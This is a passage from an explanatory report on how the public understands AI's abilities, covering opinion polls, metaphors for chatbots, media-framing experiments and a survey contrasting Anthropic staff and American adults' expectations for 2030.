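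The second part depends on the task. A smaller model may write a good recipe but fail the car wash question. The third part has only indirect support, from the experiments in which people carried some of their opinion of an assistant from one task to another. A direct test would be to give a stronger model to a random half of a chatbot's free users for a month, and then ask both halves what they think AI can do.

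The product people use may shape their view of AI as much as the model does. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange, whereas a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request. Anthropic rated how much users left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. The difference was still 0.26 when the comparison was limited to Sonnet, a less capable family of models than Opus. Two people using the same model could therefore form different ideas of how much supervision it needs. However, the ratings measure only how much users delegated, and a post written from a single request may be worse than one that took 13 rounds.

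People may also be judging AI by models that no longer exist. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023, got a bad answer and never returned has no personal experience of anything newer. Gottfried and colleagues found that seven in ten people who don't use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. But the survey's main figures don't show how many of these non-users had tried a chatbot and given up.

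### Database, autocomplete or mind

People who use chatbots often don't seem to understand them any better than other people. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, analyzes a poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025. One question asked what a chatbot does when someone gives it a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
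| Guesses which words come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

The second answer best describes a language model. The share who chose it, 28%, is barely above the 25% that random guessing among four options would give. Regular users did no better than the rest, with 27% choosing the second answer and 44% choosing the database. The database answer is understandable, because many chatbots can search the web and link to the pages they find.

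The post also concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, because only 51% chose the right meaning of "hallucination". Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. But someone can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the jargon for it. Most of the non-users surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues gave possible inaccuracy as one reason they didn't use chatbots.

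#### What each picture predicts

A person's idea of how a chatbot works affects which errors they expect. Three common ideas are that it is a database, a form of autocomplete or a mind:

| Picture | Errors it leads people to expect | Results it doesn't prepare them for |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Missing or outdated entries | An invented court case, or a different answer to the same question |
| Autocomplete | Fluent nonsense, especially about anything new | A correct proof of a famous open problem |
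| Mind | The mistakes a person would make, with some sign of doubt | A confident mistake about a car wash from a system that is good at mathematics |

Lin argues that such ideas contain some truth but mistake part of the system for the whole. Language models reproduce some passages from their training text word for word, as a database would, but most of their output is a new combination of patterns from many sources. A lawyer who thinks of ChatGPT as a database has no reason to suspect that a case it cites with a name, a date and a court might not exist.

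"Autocomplete" describes how a model first learns, by predicting the next fragment of text. Developers then train it further on examples and human ratings, and build it into products with search, memory and other tools. Lin cites a test in which adding search results to GPT-4's prompt improved its factual accuracy by 33% to 49%. The model was predicting text with or without the search results, so knowing that it predicts text would not have told anyone how accurate the whole system was.

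Correcting a chatbot's mistake in conversation doesn't change the model itself. The correction lasts only while it remains in the text the model receives, unless the product stores it and supplies it again later. People who think of the chatbot as a mind may still expect it not to repeat the mistake the next day. Its apology can strengthen that expectation, because an apology from a person usually means they have learned something.

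Lin's paper is an argument with no data of its own, so it can't show how often these ideas cause mistakes, but *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how varied they are. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and sorted the answers into 20 main metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

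To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, a program replaced the word for AI with a blank and calculated which pronouns were likely to fill it:

score = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

The score is zero when human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and higher when human pronouns are more likely. The average score rose by 34% over the period, which doesn't mean that 34% more people thought of AI as human.

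The metaphors and the perceptions behind them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less, but they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted AI. Testing whether a portrayal of AI changes people's beliefs requires an experiment that assigns portrayals at random.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while others watched no video. Everyone then rated how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings. The machine and tool videos didn't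 lower them, though they did affect trust and general feelings about the models.

The result held in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later. This experiment also tested how people used a model's answers to factual questions, and those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. A short explanation can therefore change which errors people accept, at least soon after they hear it.

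### What the news adds

Most Americans know something about AI, including many who have never used a chatbot and must have learned about it elsewhere. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 30 years of New York Times articles. The newspaper linked AI with space weapons in 1986, chess in 1996, search engines in 2006 and driverless cars in 2016. Lin summarises more recent studies, which found that coverage after ChatGPT's release emphasised danger more and described AI in more human terms.

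Content analyses like these show what newspapers printed, but not what readers took from it. Nader and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of respondents believed that robots in the United States performed surgery by themselves, although a surgeon had to take part. Exaggerated reports could explain this belief, but so could the phrase "robotic surgery", which sounds as if the robot is in charge.

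*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a study of American opinion in 2024 and 2025, found that people's strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. This matches the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but this study, too, leaves open whether the coverage caused the concern. Journalists may also be writing about dangers because their readers already worry about them.

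#### An experiment on humanlike language

Critics of AI coverage often object to phrases such as "the model thinks", because they may lead readers to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

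The main groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. One text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute a difference in how much people's views changed to the wording.

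The wording made almost no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who was to blame when AI caused harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether it was good for society. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would match teachers. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five and weakly suggested an effect on the question about teachers. A small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading, is still possible.

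Another 97 participants read openly alarming articles, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, a measure of the strength of evidence, was about 37 for safety testing, meaning the results were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. For AI's effect on society, it was over 147,000.

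The alarming articles made people think worse of AI but didn't clearly make them think it more capable. The evidence favoured no change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers, and it was inconclusive on whether the articles changed people's belief that humans might lose control of AI.

The evidence about the alarming articles is weaker than the evidence from the comparison of wordings, because it comes from comparing readers' answers before and after reading, without a comparison group that read something else. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions themselves could explain part of that shift. The result about society is more convincing because that question was the same both times.

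Chen and colleagues' companion video had an effect and Hou and colleagues' humanlike wording did not, perhaps because the video conveyed much more. It presented language models as possible social partners with intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the language of their articles, not the content. The two experiments also measured different things. A person could come to believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing their mind about whether it will replace teachers.

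### What people take from fiction

Films and games tend to give AI a body, a gender and either very good or very bad intentions. When Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, 36.7% described AI in one word as a robot or android. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind, and about three in ten named chatbots, while one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the answers suggest that familiar products may have replaced film robots in many people's minds.

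People who got their information about AI from entertainment held fairly similar beliefs to those who got it from the news. Both groups were more likely than other people to think AI could replace human jobs, with ratios of 1.39 for entertainment and 1.45 for news. Getting information from entertainment made no clear difference to whether people thought AI could take over the world. Most people used more than one source, so the effect of any single source is hard to isolate.

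Larger differences appeared between people who found AI in entertainment realistic and people who didn't:

| Belief | Found it realistic | Found it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, and the gaps are largest in the first and third rows. The paper describes the first as "nearly 4 times more likely", but that is the ratio of the odds, (153/208) / (23/126) ≈ 4. The ratio of the percentages is 2.8. The paper reports the gap in the second row as significant, but judging by the counts alone, it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

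These are all correlations. Watching *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, might persuade someone that such a relationship is possible, but someone who already thought so would also be more likely to call the film realistic. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned people to watch the film.

The AI in such stories usually has all-round intelligence, which makes it seem reasonable to project human traits onto it. One person in the study's focus groups thought that a real disaster would instead come from an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which roughly describes a jagged profile.

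### Do some educated people deny what AI can do?

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think that a further source of mistaken beliefs is motivation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people dislike AI because of its effects on jobs, art or the environment, or because they distrust the companies that make it.
2. People find it hard to believe that something they dislike works well.
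3. Some educated groups have extra reasons for doubt. Political activists may see talk of powerful AI as advertising or as a distraction from corporate power, and professionals may not want to believe that a machine can do their work.
4. These people avoid AI or dismiss good results as hype, so they rarely see evidence that would change their minds.

Similar motives could affect AI's supporters. Someone who believes AI will only help people achieve their goals has a reason to doubt that it could become powerful enough to escape human control. Those who make the argument also have a stake in it, since warnings about very powerful AI won't persuade anyone who doubts it will be powerful.

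The evidence for the argument is thin. It consists mostly of hostile comments in online forums, conversations with sceptical friends, and cases of people dismissing real footage of robots as AI-generated. People who post angry comments aren't a random sample of any profession or political movement. Some of them may not be denying that AI is capable. Someone who writes that a chatbot "understands nothing" may mean that it has no mind, while accepting that it can write a working program. Lin similarly distinguishes competence (what a system can do) from agency (whether it has beliefs or intentions).

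People who dislike AI don't always doubt its abilities. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots, but also more likely to expect AI to have a bad effect on society. About two-thirds of Americans say that AI is advancing too fast, which people who thought it was useless would be unlikely to say.

#### Doubts that come from experience

Professionals may have good reasons for their doubts, because they notice errors in their own field that other people miss and know parts of the job that a test leaves out. A lawyer who has found invented cases in a chatbot's draft can distrust the next draft without having a political motive. Nader and colleagues cite research in which doctors said that the media exaggerated what AI had achieved. Most of the public believed that surgical robots worked alone, which supports the doctors' view.

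In Anthropic's survey, users with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than users in their first year of work did. Both groups could have been right about their own work, because senior jobs involve more of what users said AI would never be able to do. The most common answers concerned judgement and knowledge of the situation, and experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. Experienced workers might also have been protecting their status.

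Fear of losing a job doesn't explain the pattern well. Early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs, and they also said that AI could do the largest share of their work. If fear led people to deny what AI can do, the most worried should have given the lowest estimates. However, the survey covered only regular Claude users, so it would have missed anyone who refuses to use AI.

Even well-founded doubts can be wrong when people extend them to newer models or unrelated tasks. Researchers could test whether professionals' doubts come from expertise or dislike by asking them to predict how a named model will do on specific tasks, inside and outside their field, and paying them for accuracy. Expertise should make their predictions better than other people's within their field, while dislike should lead them to underestimate the model on both kinds of task. The payment might, however,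 make them more careful than they would be in an online argument.

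## What polls find about AI's abilities and pace

Polls about AI mostly ask one of four things: what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, whether people welcome that pace, and whether they trust AI or the people in charge of it. News reports often treat an answer to one of these as an answer to another, although the same person can seem like a believer in AI when asked about its ability and a sceptic when asked about trust. For example, a translator could think that AI translates as well as she does and is improving faster than she expected, but also that this is bad for her and that no court should use an AI translation until a person has checked it.

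### What "too fast" means

In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% thought it was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) had also said AI was advancing too quickly.

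People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its actual speed with the speed they would like. A teacher who thinks chatbots write poor essays may still say that AI is moving too fast for schools, while an investor who expects it to outdo every human expert may call the pace about right. Answering "too fast" suggests that someone thinks AI is having an effect, but it doesn't show which tasks they think AI can do.

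Asking people about their expectations comes closer to measuring how fast they think AI is developing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The answers still aren't estimates of speed, because they depend on what each person had expected.

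The gap between the parties also differs between the two questions. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (76% and 54%), but only 7 points more likely to tell Quinnipiac that it was moving faster than expected (58% and 51%). The polls were six months apart and may define party supporters differently. Still, the results are consistent with the parties disagreeing more about how fast AI should develop than about how fast it is developing.

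Support for a slowdown depends heavily on the options people get. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four choices for what AI companies should do. In total, 77% wanted them either to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%) or to slow down (47%). The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

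Anthropic (2026) got a much lower figure from a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, and only 27% included slowing AI development for safety. Some who favoured a slowdown may have left it out because they thought other measures mattered more.

Forecasts are a better test of beliefs about speed, because events can prove them wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes public forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The public's median forecast for AI's score in 2030 was 25 points below AI experts' median, so it was at most 75%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The public had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at these problems.

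### What people think AI can do now

Anthropic's survey is the most detailed of these polls on present abilities. It listed 14 workplace tasks and asked how well an AI tool "could perform this task today". For research, 75% said AI was as good as people or better, compared with 44% for service and support, the lowest-rated task.

Anthropic counted the top three points of a five-point scale as "as good or better", so the 75% presumably includes many people who thought AI was about equal to humans. People who answered "don't know" stayed in the total, so the other 56% didn't all think AI was worse than people at service and support.

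It is hard to say whether 75% was too high, because "research" covers so much. In late 2025, AI could already beat people at finding ten articles on a subject in a minute, but it was much weaker at producing an account that a lawyer could rely on. The legal research tools described earlier made too many errors for that, so anyone who thought they were as dependable as a careful lawyer was overestimating them.

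The lower rating for service and support looks more sensible. When Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on airline customer service, every model was inconsistent, including some released after Anthropic's survey. A fair comparison would also need the error rate of human staff.

Other polls ask about AI's abilities less directly. In March, 56% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat confident they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake, which is in effect a judgment of how well AI can fool them. But 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it, and that figure leaves out everyone who never found out. Some of the confident people were probably underestimating AI, though the totals don't prove it, because all of the 28% could have come from the 42% who weren't confident.

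Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* that three-quarters of Americans think AI is incapable of making ethical decisions. We can't test whether they are right without knowing what they meant. A chatbot can recommend a course of action in a moral dilemma and give reasons for it, but some respondents may have meant that a machine has no conscience.

The clearest overestimate comes from the older survey in the previous section, in which most people believed that surgical robots worked without a surgeon.

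A better poll would name a model and ask people to predict its score on a test that researchers could then run. For example, it could ask how many of 100 photographs of clock faces ChatGPT would read correctly. Comparing the predictions with the actual score would show how much people overestimate or underestimate the model on that task.

#### Able but unwelcome

People can rate AI highly at a task and still not want to use it for that task. In Anthropic's survey, nearly half of respondents wanted no AI in their own work even for research and data analysis, two of the tasks respondents thought AI did best. Respondents were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it was good at, so beliefs about ability seem to matter.

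CBS News (2026) asked 2,500 adults in March what AI should do. People who didn't want it handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis. They may have doubted that AI could do these jobs well, or wanted a person to be responsible even if it could.

In a March poll, Quinnipiac separated these two reasons by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Wanting both can be reasonable, since a doctor may catch mistakes that the AI misses. But the 14% chose the less accurate reader, so doubts about the AI's accuracy can't explain their answer unless they rejected the premise.

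### Trust and concern

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in its answers, in the companies that make it or in the officials who regulate it. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 21% of Americans said they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. The question is close to one about AI's reliability, but the answers also depend on how well people can spot errors.

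Trust in companies is also low, although the figure depends on the question. In September, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

The choice of cut-off also affects how confident the public appears. When Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2% said a great deal, 6% quite a bit and 25% some. A headline writer could accurately report that 8% were highly confident or that 33% had at least some confidence.

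Answers about regulation may have more to do with politics than with AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that between surveys in August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. In that time, a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one.

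Many people are concerned about AI, but not necessarily because they think it works badly. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more likely to be excited about AI (44% compared with 12%).

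### Differences between countries

Countries differ most in how people feel about AI and how they expect it to affect their lives. In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said these products made them nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous.

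Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If this habit were more common in some countries, people there would appear both more excited and more nervous. The habit can't be the whole explanation, because respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, but fewer than half were nervous.

About two-thirds of people in the United States and Canada expected AI to eliminate jobs, whereas more than 60% in Japan, Mexico, India and several other countries expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated. The share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. None of these questions was about how well AI performs a task, so people in different countries could answer them differently and still agree about what AI can do.

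Some gaps between countries may come from who took the survey. Stanford HAI also describes an online survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Yet data on whole populations show that people in richer countries generally use AI more. The Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole, which would raise Nigeria's figure. But the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

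### What has changed since 2018

Pollsters can measure a trend only by asking the same question more than once, and few did so in the early years. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on public opinion, cites a 2018 survey in which only 28% of American adults knew that recommendations on Netflix or Amazon used AI. This is a useful starting point, but comparing it with answers to a different question from 2026 would not show a trend.

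The early series that exist show different trends. In the World Risk Poll, the share of North Americans who expected AI mostly to harm people in their country over the next 20 years fell from 47% in 2019 to 34% in 2021. This is not clear evidence of growing optimism, because the share who expected it mostly to help also fell, from 41% to 33%, as more people had no opinion. In Britain, a government survey found a small shift towards positive views between 2019 and 2022. In the United States, Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, about the same share as in 2015.

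After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Americans heard much more about AI and became more worried. The share who told Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. The share was 48% in February 2026, but Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) notes that the question no longer included a sentence describing AI. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

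Americans' views of AI have worsened again since 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved in the two years before that (Gallup, 2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

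Not all other countries have followed this trend. Across the countries in the Ipsos survey, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, the share rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, though both started from a low level.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, more Americans came to expect harm from AI, but Quinnipiac University Poll found that their trust in its information hardly changed. The share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% over the same period.

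None of these American series tracks beliefs about specific abilities. A German survey did so between 2020 and 2024, with about a thousand people in each round saying which tasks they thought AI could do at all. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey, which could eventually provide a similar record for the United States.

### How far to trust the answers

#### Invented opinions

People often answer questions about things they have hardly thought about, especially if the poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer. Pew offered it when it asked about AI's pace, and 16% chose it. The three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody unsure:

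| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% | +1 |
| About right | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% | +6 |
| Not sure or no answer | 16% | about 1% | −15 |

One explanation is that people who would have told Pew they weren't sure mostly gave AP-NORC one of the two answers other than "too fast". If so, "too fast" is the most reliable of the three results. But opinion could also have changed over the seven months, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI development in the United States. A pollster could find out by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

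Pollsters can also see how firm people's opinions are by asking the same people twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes 1,241 adults who answered surveys in both February–March and June–July. Their two answers about AI's likely impact on the United States had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so the first answers accounted for about 41% of the variation in the second (0.64²).

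Some people had probably changed their minds, but that can't explain all the changes in their answers. Answers about how much people had heard about AI had a correlation of only 0.56 between February and June, although nobody can have heard less in total by June. Much of the movement probably came from people using the scale differently the second time. Individual changes can also cancel out, and the share of all respondents who expected a negative impact fell only from 42% to 39%.

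#### Unclear meanings of "AI"

People answering a poll about "AI" decide for themselves what they are judging. As the previous section noted, many Americans think first of chatbots and some of robots or science fiction. Another 7% told Pew that they thought of images or videos. Two people can both say that AI is advancing too quickly, one thinking of *The Terminator* and the other tired of fake pictures on Facebook.

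People also use AI without knowing it. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 international survey in which 68% had used common tools that contain AI, but 41% didn't know the tools contained it. Someone who doesn't count email filters or product recommendations as AI will leave them out when judging how useful or reliable it is. Quinnipiac therefore began its March questions by describing AI as technology that lets computers do typically human tasks, such as creating text and images. That description narrows the meaning, but it also puts particular examples in people's minds.

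#### Online panels

Some pollsters recruit people at random, while others rely on volunteers who sign up to take surveys online. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen, which makes it easier to generalize from the results. Dreksler and colleagues analyzed the sampling methods of 112 studies and found that only 18% used random samples, while 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments.

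Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 people from an online panel run by the polling company YouGov. The margin of error was 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation, not differences between people who join online panels and everyone else. Anthropic adjusted the results for age, education and other characteristics. The survey could still overstate how highly Americans rate AI if panel members are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education.

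Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said so in a May poll by YouGov and The Economist. Differences in samples and wording could explain why this figure is higher than Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September, so the polls alone don't show that alarm rose in spring and faded by autumn.

#### Question order

Earlier questions can affect later answers by bringing certain thoughts to mind. Quinnipiac's March poll asked people how concerned they were about AI immediately before asking whether it was moving faster than they had expected. In Pew's list of questions, the one about pace follows two about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Thinking about possible harm could make people more likely to answer "too quickly", but neither poll tested this.

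Pollsters can reduce order effects by varying the order of questions and answers. Pew reversed "too quickly" and "too slowly" for some respondents, in case people favoured the option they saw first. It also randomized whether respondents rated their confidence in the government or in companies first.

### Do errors change what people think AI can do?

None of these polls asked people which AI errors they had seen and then how well they thought AI could do particular tasks. The closest is Pew Research Center's question about why people don't use chatbots. Doubts about accuracy were a major reason for 45% of non-users, but their answers don't show whether they had seen an error, heard about one or assumed that chatbots make them.

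Comparing users with non-users doesn't answer the question either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users have probably seen more errors, but they have also seen more good results, and people who already liked AI were more likely to become heavy users.

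A poll could ask people whether they remember a well-known AI failure, such as the advice to eat rocks, and then ask how often a named chatbot would get certain tasks right. Even if those who remember the failure give lower estimates, they might remember it because they already doubted AI. To test whether the failure itself changes beliefs, the pollster would have to show it to a random half of the sample before asking for estimates.

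## Why the public and AI developers expect different futures

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of Americans mostly the same questions about AI. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they expected very different things from it by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then.

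### Who answered, and what they answered

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments and didn't weight their answers. Half of the public respondents answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the employees answered about 2030.

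Both groups saw a list of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and predicted when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. The question was only about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left these answers out, so the 39% is a share of those who gave an opinion. As a share of everyone asked, it would be between 31% and 34%. Staff couldn't choose "don't know", but they could skip questions.

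When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The five-point rise in a month is probably too large to be chance alone in samples this large.

The two groups also differed on their own jobs and on the economy:

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
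| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| What most expect US unemployment to be in 2030 | About 8% or lower | Above 12% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public's answers in the first two rows come from people with jobs, and those in the third row come from people who use AI at work. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, is the source of the unemployment figures and gives the current rate as 4.2%.

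Anthropic's staff therefore expected more from AI but were no more optimistic about its effects. People who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and his co-authors think the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, and conclude that they don't seem to hold different theories of the labour market.

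### Where the growth figures come from

The researchers calculated the growth figures in the last row by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so the figures are not anyone's own forecast. The model comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of mental work, which raises productivity but also displaces workers, who then have to look for jobs in other occupations.

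An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years. Doubling takes 13 years at 5.4%, and 32 years at last year's US rate of 2.2%. Korinek and colleagues also describe an "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, nearly one in five people who do such work is unemployed, and the economy grows by 15% a year. The median employee's answers imply even faster growth. The public's answers also imply a boom, since 5.4% is more than double last year's rate. Many people in both groups might have rejected these growth rates if they had seen them.

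The model also included only people who had answered every relevant question. That left 3,259 members of the public, roughly 59% of those who answered about 2030, compared with 82% of the staff. The public's 5.4% therefore describes the people who were surest of their views.

#### How the researchers divide the gap

Economic forecasts can differ because people disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how quickly and widely others will use it. To separate these causes, the researchers asked about AI's abilities, its adoption, how independently it would work, how much time it would save, and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs. They estimated that beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%.

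A division like this can't be exact, because the parts multiply each other. Suppose that the public expects AI to help with 40% of work and save a quarter of the time on it, while the staff expect it to help with 60% and save three quarters. (These numbers are invented.) The expected savings are then

public: 0.40 × 25% = 10% of all working time

staff: 0.60 × 75% = 45% of all working time.

If we replace the public's belief about time saved with the staff's, the public's figure rises from 10% to 30%, so that belief seems to explain 20 of the 35 points. If we first replace the public's belief about how much work AI can help with, their figure rises to 15%, and the belief about time saved then explains the remaining 30 points. The belief about time saved is the larger cause either way, but its exact share depends on which belief we replace first.

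### What counts as a Nobel-level discovery

"Nobel-level discovery" can mean a discovery as important as those that win Nobel Prizes, or one that wins a prize itself. The science prizes go to people, often decades after the work. Someone who thought the question was about winning could therefore have answered no for 2030 while believing AI would soon make great discoveries.

It is also unclear how much human help an AI can have and still get credit for a discovery. Two Google DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. One respondent might count that as a discovery by AI, and another as a discovery by people with a good tool. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came three months after the survey, raises the same question, and mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

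Misreading is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If everyone who misread the question said no, no staff misread it, and the two groups otherwise agreed, about 57% of the public would have had to misread it to bring the figure down from 91% to 39% (1 − 39/91). The gap is just as wide on the questions about people's own jobs, which don't mention prizes. Researchers could make the question clearer by asking whether AI will make a discovery that a panel of scientists judges as important as recent prize-winning work, with people doing no more than setting the problem.

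### Different experience of the tools

Anthropic's staff use AI far more than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also found that the same employees produced more over time as they adopted new tools. According to IT之家, staff have larger budgets for using AI and often try models before their release. Much of the public uses weaker products or no chatbot at all.

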